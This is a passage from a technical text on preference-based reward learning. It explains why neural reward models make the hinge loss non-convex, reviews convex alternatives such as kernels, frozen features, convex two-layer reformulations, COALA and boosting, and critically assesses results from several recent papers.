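Every convexity result so far relied on the return gap z being an affine function of the parameters. With a neural reward, z is nonlinear in the parameters, so the hinge loss max(0, m − z) may not be convex in them, even though it is still convex in z.

### Why convexity needs an affine gap

Suppose that the hinge loss of a pair is convex in θ for every margin m. Take two parameter vectors a and b and a mixture c = ta + (1 − t)b, and choose m larger than the gap at all three points. Each loss is then m − z, and convexity gives

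m − z(c) ≤ t(m − z(a)) + (1 − t)(m − z(b)),

which simplifies to z(c) ≥ tz(a) + (1 − t)z(b). The gap is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never falls below a line joining two of its points. Now suppose that the person had preferred the other trajectory. The gap changes sign, so the same argument shows that −z is concave and z is convex. Only an affine function is both.

If this holds for every pair, the return must be a fixed part plus a weighted sum of fixed features, which is essentially the linear reward. The return can also include any term that is the same for all trajectories, because that term cancels in the gap.

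The argument needs arbitrarily large margins. With a single margin m and both orders of the pair, the gap has to be affine only near parameters where it lies between −m and m. A total loss can also be convex for a particular data set even if some of its terms are not. Neither exception helps much with a network that has two or more trainable layers, because its output contains products of weights.

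### The smallest network

The simplest such network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, r(x) = u·v·x. With margin m = 1 and one pair whose feature difference is 1, the loss is max(0, 1 − uv). This is the two-valley loss from the earlier learned-feature example. It is 0 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 halfway between them.

This example is small enough to work out exactly what training does. While uv is below 1, each step adds ηv to u and ηu to v. The sum u + v is therefore multiplied by 1 + η at every step, and the difference u − v by 1 − η. With η = 0.1:

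| Start (u, v) | End | Steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.2) | (1.05, 0.97) | 20 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.5) | (−0.97, −1.05) | 20 | 0 |
| (0.005, −0.002) | (1.08, 1.08) | 69 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | approaches (0, 0) | never finishes | approaches 1 |

The sign of u + v at the start determines which valley the search ends up in. The first two searches still learn the same reward, because the reward depends only on the product uv. The search fails only if u + v starts at exactly zero, which almost never happens with a random start. The main practical problem is that a search starting near the origin takes longer to leave it, because the slope there is small.

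Most networks also apply a non-linear function in each hidden unit, which can create local minima where the loss is above zero. A common choice is the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take r(x) = v·max(0, ux), and suppose that the person prefers x = 2 to x = 1. If u is positive, the gap is uv as before. If u is negative, the unit outputs zero for both inputs, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 1, and no small change to u or v changes the loss. Every point with negative u is therefore a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there stays there, even though the loss at (u, v) = (1, 1) is 0.

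### Swapping hidden units

Networks with more units have another source of non-convexity, which does not depend on the details of the data. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and x is its position, with −1 at the left wall, 0 in the middle and 1 at the right wall. A person prefers either wall to the middle. No reward of the form wx can satisfy both preferences, but a network with two ReLU units can:

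r(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

This reward is 1 at each wall and 0 in the middle, so with m = 1 the loss is zero. The input weights are 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. Swapping the two units changes the parameter vector but not the reward, so the loss is still zero. Halfway between the two parameter vectors, both input weights are 0, so the reward is zero everywhere and the total loss is 2.

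Reordering the k units in a layer doesn't change the reward. If the loss were convex, averaging the parameter vectors for all the orderings would therefore fit the data at least as well. But averaging makes the units identical, and k identical units can represent only what one unit can, so extra units would never improve the fit. They do improve it in the corridor, because the output of a single ReLU unit can only rise or only fall from left to right, so it can't score both walls above the middle.

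### What this costs, and what it doesn't

With a linear reward, a search that stops making progress has reached the lowest possible loss, and the dual problem can be used to prove it. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, because the slope can be zero at a point where the loss is not the lowest possible. If training stops at a total loss of 5, the preferences may contradict each other, the network may be too small, or the search may have started in a bad place. The loss alone isn't enough to tell which, and another random start may give a different result.

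Even without convexity, a network that reaches zero hinge loss on the training data has reached a global minimum, because hinge losses can't be negative. Training can often reach zero, since a network large enough to give every trajectory its own return can satisfy any set of preferences that contains no contradictions. This test doesn't work for the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. It also fails for the hinge loss if a weight penalty is added, because the minimum total loss is then above zero and unknown.

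Many rewards can have zero loss, and reaching zero doesn't show which of them training has found. The linear case had the same problem, since different step sizes gave the delivery robot's reward different weights on collisions. A small penalty made the solution unique there, but it can't do so here, because swapping two different hidden units changes neither the loss nor the penalty.

### Very wide networks are almost linear

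Near its starting parameters θ₀, any smooth network is approximately linear:

R_θ(τ) ≈ R_θ₀(τ) + ∇R_θ₀(τ)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is affine in θ, with the gradient at initialization in place of the feature total. If training stays where this approximation is accurate, the hinge loss is almost convex there. Training can stay there in very wide networks because each weight has to move only slightly.

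A wider version of the small network shows how this works. Take n copies of the product and divide by √n:

z = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ)/√n,

with every weight starting at 1 or −1. At the start, the gradient of z has length √2 whatever n is, so raising the gap by about 1 takes a total movement of about 0.7. Spread over 2n weights, that is 1/(2√n) each. The error of the linear approximation is at most the squared total movement divided by 2√n, which comes to 0.25 for n = 1 and 0.0025 for n = 10,000.

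The title of a 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues states the general result: *Wide neural networks of any depth evolve as linear models under gradient descent*. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) cites it. The result suits the hinge loss better than the logistic loss, because under the hinge loss the weights stop moving once every pair has met its margin. The logistic loss keeps changing the weights and may eventually move them out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

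However, the result depends on how the outputs are scaled, here by 1/√n. A larger margin also requires the weights to move further, and so a wider network. Most importantly, a network that stays almost linear keeps the features it had at its random start, which largely defeats the main reason for using a network, to learn better features than a designer could name. The result also has little bearing on a reward network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, like the one in the earlier study of causal confusion.

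### The training procedure

Training a neural reward repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. Feed each step of both trajectories through the same network, and add up the discounted outputs to get two returns.
3. Compute max(0, m − z) for each pair and average over the batch.
4. Use backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the loss for every weight by working backwards from the output, and move the weights a small step against the slope.

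*Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) trains a network with a hinge loss in this way, but on pairs of single actions instead of trajectories. It uses two identical copies of one network, which it calls a "Siamese" scheme. The network outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost, chosen so that the cost is convex in the action. This makes finding the best action tractable after training, but it does not make the loss convex in the network's weights.

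The loss depends only on the two sums, so the comparisons don't determine how the network divides a return among the steps. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the logistic loss, makes the same point. Its reward network also learns to predict the reasons people gave for their choices, which adds information that the choices alone lack. The two clips in each of its comparisons share the same start, goal and obstacles, so differences in the surroundings can't explain a preference.

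### Scale, length and weight decay

A freshly initialised network should give small return gaps, so that the average loss starts near m. On long trajectories, the gaps can be large because small outputs add up over many steps. If the initial gaps have a typical size of 50 and m = 1, the average loss starts at about 20, and nearly half of the pairs already meet their margins by chance. The early training steps then go towards undoing these random gaps.

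Clip length also affects the choice of learning rate η. The gradient of a return is a sum with one term per time step, so its norm can grow in proportion to the number of time steps T. One update changes the gap by roughly η times the squared norm of the gap's gradient, so the change can grow as T². A learning rate that works for 10-step clips may be up to 100 times too large for 100-step clips.

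When all trajectories have the same length, dividing each return by T fixes both problems, and a margin of 1 then means an average advantage of 1 per step. When lengths differ, dividing by T compares average rewards instead of totals, but using totals brings back the earlier problem of a constant reward per step.

The absolute scale of the learned reward matters less. Krack and colleagues point out that a loss based only on order lets them combine tasks with different reward scales and train on success-or-failure labels or the order of frames in a demonstration.

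Weight decay, the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² in network training, has a less predictable effect than it does on a linear reward. With r = wx and a single pair as before, the best w is 1 for λ up to 1 and 1/λ beyond that, so the gap shrinks gradually. With r = uvx, the penalty for a given product w = uv is smallest when u = v = √w, where it equals λw. The total loss is then 1 − w + λw for w between 0 and 1, so the best w is 1 if λ is below 1 and 0 if it is above. Raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a reward that meets its margin into one that is zero everywhere, whereas the linear fit would still have a gap of 0.91.

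Multiplying the margin by a constant also no longer has the same effect as multiplying λ by it, as it did for a linear reward. In this two-layer network, substituting u = √m u′ and v = √m v′ factors m out of both the hinge loss and the penalty, so the best reward with margin m is m times the best reward with margin 1 and the same λ. The margin can still affect which minimum training reaches, because it changes how large the starting weights are relative to the target.

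### Signs of trouble

Most faults produce recognisable patterns in the loss, the return gaps, and the share of pairs that still fall short of their margins, all of which are easy to record during training.

| Fault | How it shows | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting returns too large | The first average loss is far above m | Smaller starting weights in the last layer |
| Steps too large | The loss jumps up and down while returns grow | A smaller η |
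| Collapse to a constant reward | All gaps are near 0 and the average loss stays at m | Less weight decay or a new random start |
| Reward for length | Predicted returns closely follow the number of steps | Pairs of equal length |
| Too few active pairs | Most batches have zero loss and the weights barely move | Larger batches |
| Bad starting point | Training loss differs widely between random seeds | More seeds or a wider network |
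| Too little data | All seeds fit the training pairs but rank new trajectories differently | More comparisons |
| Overfitting | Loss on held-out pairs rises while training loss falls | Stopping at the lowest held-out loss |

If the training losses differ between seeds, the optimisation is the cause. If the losses agree but the learned rewards differ, more training won't help, because the comparisons don't determine a single reward. Rewards from different seeds need a common scale before their sizes can be compared, but their rankings can be compared directly.

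Without weight decay, training halts by itself once every pair meets its margin, but held-out performance may have peaked well before that.

### Preferences from an automaton

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, applies this loss to trajectories, with a program instead of a person supplying the preferences. The method is meant for tasks in which the value of an action depends on what happened earlier. In Dungeon Quest, one of the paper's games, the agent needs a key to open a chest containing a sword, and it can defeat a dragon only with both the sword and a shield.

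A deterministic finite automaton describes the required order. It is a small diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is a move triggered by an event, such as picking up the key. The task is complete when the automaton reaches an accepting state. Someone still has to design the automaton, but nobody has to choose numerical rewards.

Alinejad and colleagues rank trajectories with one of two scores. The first is

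score(τ) = w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

where w_s is much larger than w_d. With weights of 100 and 1, for example, a trajectory that completes two subgoals and ends six squares from the next one scores 194. One that completes a single subgoal and ends one square from the next scores 99, so the first wins. The number of steps doesn't enter the score.

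The second score adds up a value for each arrow that the trajectory follows in the automaton. These values come from a "teacher" agent that has learned the same task in a simpler environment. Each value is the teacher's average expected long-term reward when following that arrow. This version therefore relies on a numerical reward, but only in the simpler environment. A combined score adds the first and second scores.

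The higher-scoring trajectory becomes τ⁺, and the size of the difference isn't used after that. Training then minimises the total hinge loss on the discounted returns. The reward for a step depends on the environment's state, the action and the automaton's current state. The automaton's state is needed because walking up to the dragon should earn a high reward only when the agent has the sword and shield. The margin m is the same for every pair. The paper lists m as a setting but doesn't give its value or describe the network's architecture.

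Neither the main text nor the appendices discuss convexity, though a convex loss would have been possible in the small grid worlds. A lookup table with one entry for every combination of square, automaton state and action is a linear reward, so the total hinge loss is convex in its entries. For a 7 × 7 grid with, say, five automaton states and four actions, the table has 980 entries. However, it can't generalise to combinations that never appear in the data.

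The method has two versions. In the static version, an agent acting at random generates the trajectories, the program fits the reward once, and a new agent trains on it. In the dynamic version, the current agent generates new trajectories, the automaton ranks them, the program updates the reward, and the agent trains again. These steps repeat until performance settles. The dynamic version should matter most for long tasks, because a random agent will rarely reach the later subgoals and so will give the reward model few examples of them.

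The experiments covered four grid worlds, continuous versions of them, and two larger tasks: a car that collects items on hilly ground and a warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. The alternatives included a hand-written reward of +3 for each correct subgoal, −1 for each one out of order, −0.1 per step, and +9 for finishing correctly. Three others derived rewards from the automaton or from a logical formula.

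The dynamic version eventually earned the most reward per training step in two of the grid worlds. In the other two, both versions were competitive with the alternatives and often better. Both also beat every alternative on the car and warehouse tasks. The results are shown as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper also describes one alternative, the reward machine, inconsistently. The main text gives a reward of +1 for each correct transition, while an appendix gives +5, plus another +10 at the end.

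The exact figures are for the second score, which had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward earned and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed across 200 Dungeon Quest trajectories. In another test, Alinejad and colleagues had an agent continue 50 times from the end of each of 200 partial trajectories. The agent finished the task 94% of the time after trajectories that scored above the median, and 73% of the time after the others. These results are good evidence that the automaton ranks trajectories sensibly, but they don't measure whether the reward network learned that ranking.

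### What the near-optimality theorem assumes

Alinejad and colleagues also prove that their agent comes within ε of the best possible performance on the true objective. The theorem has four assumptions:

- A true return R* exists, and it is higher for the preferred trajectory of every pair by at least some fixed amount.
- The reward model can represent the same order as R*.
- Training on enough pairs makes the learned return differ from R* by at most ε_r on most trajectories.
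- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, which minimising a hinge loss doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true gaps are all 5 and the margin is 1. A reward with gaps of 1 and a reward with gaps of 500 both have zero loss, but neither is close to the true return. The assumption also requires training to find a good minimum, which non-convexity makes uncertain.

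There is also a gap in coverage, because the third assumption concerns trajectories like those in the training data, whereas the proof requires the learned return to be accurate on trajectories that the trained agent produces. An extra error term, ε_t, accounts for the difference, but the theorem does not bound it. This leaves the reasonable but much weaker claim that an agent maximising the learned return will do nearly as well as possible if that return is close to the true one wherever it matters.

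An appendix gives a second bound. Its first term is 2ε_r/(1 − γ)², where ε_r is now the largest error in the reward for a single step. With γ = 0.99 and ε_r = 0.01, this term is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two agents' discounted returns differ by at most 100, so the bound would be uninformative.

### Statistical guarantees for linear and neural rewards

More careful guarantees exist for the logistic loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is linear with weights θ*. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the logistic loss on n comparisons with d features. Leaving out a small correction, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

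√(average of (θ̂ᵀΔ − θ*ᵀΔ)² over the pairs) ≤ (C/κ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. The left-hand side is the typical error in the return gaps of the compared pairs, and halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The number κ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have over the possible range of gaps. It falls quickly as gaps grow, to about 1/22,000 at a gap of 10, because people who almost always agree reveal little about the size of a gap. The bound can therefore be very weak for long trajectories with large returns.

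Even a convex problem solved exactly can lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which an agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. This happens because an action that rarely appears in the data can get too high a reward by chance, and the agent then chooses it. They instead judge each policy by its lowest value under any plausible weights, which makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted weights became steadily more accurate under both methods, but choices improved only under the second.

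For a reward that is not linear in its parameters, their bound has an additional term that depends on how sharply the reward curves. This term doesn't shrink as the data grow, and they leave open whether it can be removed. For neural networks, no bound on the distance between the learned and true parameters could shrink to zero in general, because different parameters can give the same reward. For example, if the true reward is uvx with u = v = 1, training may find u = v = −1.

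Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error in the reward function itself. They consider deep ReLU networks and comparisons between single actions. The true reward can be any function that is smooth enough, provided that the data compare every pair of actions often enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−β/(d + 2β)),

where N is the number of comparisons, d is now the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true reward is. With d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many comparisons. For the linear reward, twice as many were enough. That is the price of not knowing the features in advance.

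The corresponding bound on regret, the reward lost by acting on the fitted function, is weaker still. In the same example, halving the bound takes about two million times as much data. That factor falls towards 128 if people nearly always have a clear favourite. Luo and colleagues call this assumption a margin condition, but it describes how decisively people choose and is unrelated to the margin m in the hinge loss.

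Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 simulated comparisons, repeating each setting 50 times. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose, but a broad range of sizes did nearly as well as the best.

All of these bounds concern the parameters with the lowest loss on the data, and none shows that gradient descent finds them. Luo and colleagues explicitly leave optimisation out of their analysis. Zhu and colleagues note that if a fit misses the lowest loss by a small amount, their argument still works with that amount added to the error. For a linear reward, that amount can be calculated from the dual problem, but for a network it usually can't be. The bounds also don't carry over directly to the hinge loss, which does not model how often people make mistakes, so its minimiser need not approach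 the true reward as the data grow.

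## Richer reward models that keep the problem convex

The hinge loss of a reward θᵀφ(s, a) is convex in θ as long as the features φ are fixed, even if they are non-linear in states and actions. The features can include products, thresholds or the output of a neural network with fixed weights. The loss is not convex when the reward is itself a neural network, because the fit then adjusts weights inside the network's non-linear parts.

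Adding one fixed feature, x², lets the reward fit the corridor example from the previous section, where a person prefers either wall (x = −1 or 1) to the middle (x = 0). With x and x² as features, the feature differences between wall and middle are (1, 1) for the right wall and (−1, 1) for the left wall. The weights (0, 1), which give the reward x², meet a margin of 1 on both pairs. However, the designer had to know that x² would be useful.

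### Kernels

A kernel k(x, x′) returns the inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) of the features of two steps without computing the features. For a single input, (1 + xx′)² is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x′, x′²). With 20 inputs and a power of 5, the same formula covers 53,130 features but takes about 20 multiplications. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²) corresponds to infinitely many features.

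The functions that a kernel can represent form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The reward at any step is still an inner product in this space, so it is linear in the unknown reward function. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses this model so that the reward is not restricted to a finite list of features.

For trajectories, the kernel becomes a double sum. A feature total Φ(τ) is a discounted sum over steps, so the inner product of two feature totals compares every step of one trajectory with every step of the other:

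K(τ, τ′) = Φ(τ)ᵀΦ(τ′) = Σₜ Σᵤ γᵗ⁺ᵘ k(xₜ, x′ᵤ).

The dual of the quadratic program uses the features only through the inner products ΔᵢᵀΔⱼ, and each of these takes four trajectory kernels:

ΔᵢᵀΔⱼ = K(τᵢ⁺, τⱼ⁺) − K(τᵢ⁺, τⱼ⁻) − K(τᵢ⁻, τⱼ⁺) + K(τᵢ⁻, τⱼ⁻).

Once the program has found the dual weights αᵢ, the reward for a new step x is

r(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ [Σₜ γᵗ k(xₜ, x) over τᵢ⁺ − Σₜ γᵗ k(xₜ, x) over τᵢ⁻].

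A step gets a high reward if it resembles steps from preferred trajectories and a low one if it resembles steps from rejected ones.

In the corridor, each trajectory is a single position. With the kernel (1 + xx′)², the inner product of each pair's feature difference with itself is 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the inner product of the two pairs' differences is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Both dual weights come out as ½, and the reward is

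½[(1 + x)² − 1] + ½[(1 − x)² − 1] = x².

The fit captures the useful feature without anyone specifying it. With the Gaussian kernel, the reward is about 0.18 at each wall and −0.82 in the middle. Far outside the corridor it returns to 0, so places nobody has judged score well above the middle and nearly as high as the walls.

The main drawback of kernels is computation. Computing the kernel between two trajectories of T steps takes T² evaluations of k, and the dual has one unknown per comparison, or 52,326 for the largest training set mentioned earlier. However, those comparisons involve only 324 trajectories, and each feature difference subtracts one trajectory's feature total from another's, so the solution has the form θ = Σⱼ βⱼΦ(τⱼ) with 324 coefficients. A program can fit these coefficients directly, and the problem remains convex because each gap is linear in the βⱼ and the penalty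 on ‖θ‖² is a convex quadratic in them.

Using the reward is also slow. If each trajectory has 200 steps, calculating the reward for one new step can take 64,800 kernel evaluations, and an agent may need millions of rewards during training. *Density Matching Reward Learning* (2016), which fits a reward to an estimated density of training samples, limits this computation with a fixed set of "inducing points" uⱼ. The reward is Σⱼ αⱼk(x, uⱼ), with one coefficient αⱼ per point. With 100 points, each step takes 100 evaluations, but the reward may miss details far from these points.

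Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, analyse a kernel reward learned from whole-trajectory preferences. In each round the agent runs two policies and receives one answer, and the program refits the reward with the logistic loss and a penalty on its size. They show that the agent's average regret shrinks at least as fast as

N^(−(b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1))), with b = 1 + 2ν/d,

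apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of rounds, d is the number of inputs and ν measures the smoothness of the kernel. With ν = 2.5 and two inputs, halving this bound takes about 33 times as many comparisons. With ten inputs it takes about a billion times as many. The bound also covers the agent's need to learn how its actions change the state, and actual learning may be much faster. Even so, a convex fit with infinitely many features clearly doesn't remove the need for data.

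The kernel must stay fixed during the fit. Adjusting the width of a Gaussian kernel changes the features, so a designer should run a separate fit for each of several widths and compare them on held-out pairs, as with the discount.

### Frozen features with a trained last layer

Features can also come from a network already trained for a different purpose. The designer freezes the network, replaces its output layer with a new linear layer and fits that layer to the comparisons. Each trajectory runs through the network once, and the designer stores the trajectory's feature total. The fit is then the same quadratic program as for hand-written features.

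The loss is convex only in the last layer's weights, so its global minimum is the best fit that the frozen features allow, which may be poor. For example, freezing u at −1 in the earlier one-unit network v·max(0, ux) leaves a loss of 1 for every v. Every v is then a global minimum, but the reward can't distinguish the preferred trajectory from the other one.

Using more features makes such failures less likely. Suppose each hidden unit in the corridor example has a random, non-zero input weight that stays fixed during training. The last layer can fit both preferences if at least one of these weights is positive and at least one is negative. With two units the fit fails half of the time, but with ten it fails only once in 512 times. Random features become less practical when there are many inputs, because covering the useful combinations takes far more units.

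The very wide, almost linear networks of the previous section are a similar case. For any two inputs, the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at initialization is a kernel.

### Turning a two-layer network into a convex problem

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a way to fit the hidden layer as well without losing convexity. The idea is easiest to see in the two-weight network from the previous section. With a weight penalty, its loss is

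max(0, 1 − uv) + (λ/2)(u² + v²),

which is not convex. As in the earlier example of weight decay, the smallest penalty for a given product w = uv is λ|w|. The lowest loss is therefore the same as for the problem

max(0, 1 − w) + λ|w|,

which is convex in w. With λ = 0.5 the best w is 1, and both problems have a minimum of 0.5. The separate valleys at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have become a single point.

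A ReLU network takes more work, because a unit's output max(0, uᵀx) is not linear in u. The n steps in the data form the rows of a matrix X. For any u, some steps activate the unit and the rest give zero. There are only finitely many of these activation patterns, even though u varies continuously. Each pattern i has a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with a 1 for every active step and a 0 for every inactive one. For every u with pattern i, the unit's outputs are DᵢXu, which is linear in u.

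The convex problem therefore gives each pattern its own weight vectors, pᵢ for units that raise the reward and qᵢ for units that lower it:

minimise L(Σᵢ DᵢX(pᵢ − qᵢ)) + λ Σᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)
subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xpᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xqᵢ ≥ 0 for every pattern i.

The constraints ensure that each vector produces its pattern. They define a cone, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change which steps are active. The function L sums the step rewards into returns and calculates the total hinge loss. It is convex because every return gap is linear in those rewards. Pilanci and Ergen prove the result for the squared loss and note that it extends to any convex loss. Slides by Pilanci state the general version.

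The penalty uses the length of each vector, not its square, for the same reason that the penalty on u and v became λ|w|. This group penalty tends to set whole vectors to exactly zero, so most patterns go unused. Each remaining vector becomes one hidden unit. A vector p gives a unit with input weights p/√‖p‖ and output weight √‖p‖, while a vector q gives one with a negative output weight.

In the corridor, a unit with a positive input weight responds only to the right of the middle, and a unit with a negative one responds only to the left. Let a and b be the rewards at the right and left walls. The problem becomes

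max(0, 1 − a) + max(0, 1 − b) + λ(|a| + |b|).

For λ below 1, the solution is a = b = 1, with a total of 2λ. Converting this solution back gives max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the network from the previous section. Swapping its two units no longer produces a second solution, because each unit belongs to a particular pattern.

The two problems have the same minimum only if the network has at least as many hidden units as the convex solution has non-zero vectors. There is always a convex solution with at most n + 1 such vectors. The corridor example needs two units. A network with one unit can satisfy only one of the preferences, so its lowest loss is 1 + λ, which is above 2λ. If a network is too narrow, the convex minimum is only a lower bound on its loss.

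The number of patterns is the main obstacle. If r is the rank of X, which is at most the number of inputs, the number of patterns is at most

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 1,000 steps this allows 2,000 patterns with two inputs, about a million with three and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. The relevant n is the number of steps in all the trajectories, so 324 trajectories of 200 steps already give 64,800 rows. Pilanci and Ergen stress that for a fixed rank the running time is polynomial in n. But their bound contains the factor (n/r)³ʳ, which exceeds 10⁵⁵ for 1,000 steps and a rank of 9. They also note that no method can avoid exponential growth in the number of inputs unless P = NP.

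In practice, a program draws random vectors u, records the patterns they produce and solves the problem with only those patterns. This smaller problem is still convex, but its minimum may be higher than the full problem's. Pilanci and Ergen report that this approximation works extremely well and often better than ordinary training. The dual of the full problem can also show how far any trained network is from the best possible loss. That calculation must satisfy a constraint for every pattern, so it is hard when there are many inputs. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the approach to convolutional networks with two and three layers, where the number of constraints grows further.

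### COALA: a convex network on a frozen language model

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, combine frozen features with a convex two-layer network. Their method, COALA, takes the last internal representation of a text from a language model, which is a list of 4,096 numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training has two stages:

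1. A solver fits a two-layer network to the frozen representations as a classifier of preferred and rejected answers, using the squared loss and a sample of activation patterns.
2. The program freezes the hidden layer and refits only the output weights θ with a logistic loss.

The second loss is

log(1 + exp(γ − βy θᵀh)),

where h is the hidden layer's output, y is a label of 1 or −1, β sets the scale and γ is a positive offset that acts as a margin. Feng and Pilanci's proof of convexity concerns θ alone, with the language model and the hidden layer frozen. The second stage is thus an example of last-layer fitting. The first stage is convex too, in the weight vectors attached to the sampled patterns.

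The loss contains the representation of only one text, although Feng and Pilanci present it as a model of pairwise preferences. They start from the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but their proof then replaces the probability of the rejected answer with one minus the probability of the preferred answer. This substitution is correct if "preferred" and "rejected" are two labels for the same input, but not if they are two different answers with their own representations. The result is a classifier, and COALA also scores each candidate continuation separately when it generates text.

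The difference matters when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose the answers to an easy question have qualities 5 and 4, and the answers to a hard one have qualities 2 and 1. A pairwise loss can be satisfied on both pairs, because the better answer is 1 higher in each. A classifier that scores by quality has to accept the 2 and reject the 4, which is impossible with a single threshold.

Keeping the two answers separate in the original formula would make the loss non-convex. For example, if the preferred answer has a feature of 0 and the rejected one has a feature of 1, with β = 1 and γ = 0, the loss is log(1 + 2σ(θ)), where σ is the sigmoid. This curve levels off at both ends, so it isn't convex. Subtracting the raw scores θᵀh of the two answers instead would make the loss both pairwise and convex.

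Feng and Pilanci compared COALA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), ORPO (a related method that needs no reference model) and supervised fine-tuning alone. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three data sets. A win means a language model preferred the model's answer over GPT-4's, after a correction for length.

| Method | Tutoring dialogues | Film reviews | UltraFeedback | Reported compute, tutoring (TFLOPs) |
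|---|---|---|---|---|
| COALA | 40.9% | 27.6% | 20.6% | 1,805 |
| DPO | 40.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 10,253 |
| ORPO | 23.9% | 12.1% | 12.9% | 12,353 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.9% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 2,851 |

COALA also had the highest length-corrected win rate for two other models on all three data sets, leading DPO by 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points. But each score averages only twenty questions per judge. In a blind survey, 107 people chose among answers from the four methods. They picked COALA's answer 39.1% of the time for tutoring and 42.7% for film reviews, compared with 28.8% and 24.8% for DPO's. The reported error margins account for the number of people but not for the choice of the 25 questions in each category.

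The compute figures can't be complete counts. Running a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, so 1,805 trillion operations would cover roughly 113,000 tokens, or fewer than two for each of the 59,045 training pairs in the tutoring data. COALA's apparent saving of 82% relative to DPO may therefore not hold once all the compute is counted. The methods also ran on different hardware and software. Still, COALA never updates the language model, so it fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which is a real advantage.

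The first-stage classifier gives more direct evidence about convex fitting. The convex solver was more accurate than a standard neural network optimiser in 14 of 15 combinations of model and data set. With Llama's features it reached 90.4% on film reviews and 71.0% on tutoring, but only 57.7% on UltraFeedback, where guessing would give about 50%. A classifier can therefore be optimal for its frozen features and still be inaccurate. Feng and Pilanci expect the method to perform poorly when the features don't capture the differences between two answers, such as nuances of creative writing.

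### Boosting: convex over functions

In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) extended maximum margin planning beyond linear rewards using boosting, which adds new features one at a time during the fit. They applied the method to outdoor robot navigation and legged locomotion.

Here the unknown is the reward function r itself, rather than a list of weights. A trajectory's return is a sum of values of r, so the difference between two trajectories' returns is linear in r. The hinge loss is therefore convex in r, and so is the loss in maximum margin planning, which takes a maximum over paths.

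Each round asks how the reward should change at every step in the data. For a pair that falls short of its margin, the reward should rise along τ⁺ and fall along τ⁻. In maximum margin planning, these are the teacher's path and the path that the planner currently prefers. The program trains a simple classifier or regression model h to tell the two kinds of step apart and then updates the reward:

r ← r + ηh.

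In the corridor, suppose each h may use only one threshold. At r = 0, the total loss with m = 1 is 2. The first round can add a function that is 1 near the right wall and 0 elsewhere, which lowers the loss to 1. The second can add a function that is 1 near the left wall and 0 elsewhere, which lowers the loss to zero because the sum fits both preferences, though neither function does alone.

The method for fitting h can be non-convex, such as a decision tree or a small neural network that stops at a poor local minimum. A small step along h still lowers the hinge loss if h, summed along trajectories, favours τ⁺ over τ⁻ on average across the pairs that fall short of the margin. A poor h slows progress, but later rounds can correct it.

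This flexibility also limits the guarantee. If a round finds no useful h, the reward may be the best possible, or the search for h may have failed. The search can be very hard. Pilanci and Ergen point out that even adding a single ReLU unit optimally is a non-convex problem with no known efficient algorithm. The choice of weights remains convex. After several rounds, a designer can freeze all the functions h and refit their weights together, as for any other fixed features.

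### Convex in the parameters or convex in the input

Some networks described as convex are convex in their inputs but not in their parameters. In *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2017), Amos, Xu and Kolter design networks whose output is a convex function of some or all of the inputs. The output is convex if the weights between hidden layers are non-negative and each unit's activation function is convex and non-decreasing, as the ReLU is. Direct connections from the input to later layers may have negative weights, which restores some of the flexibility lost to the non-negativity constraint. A partially convex version is convex in the action but can depend on the state in any way.

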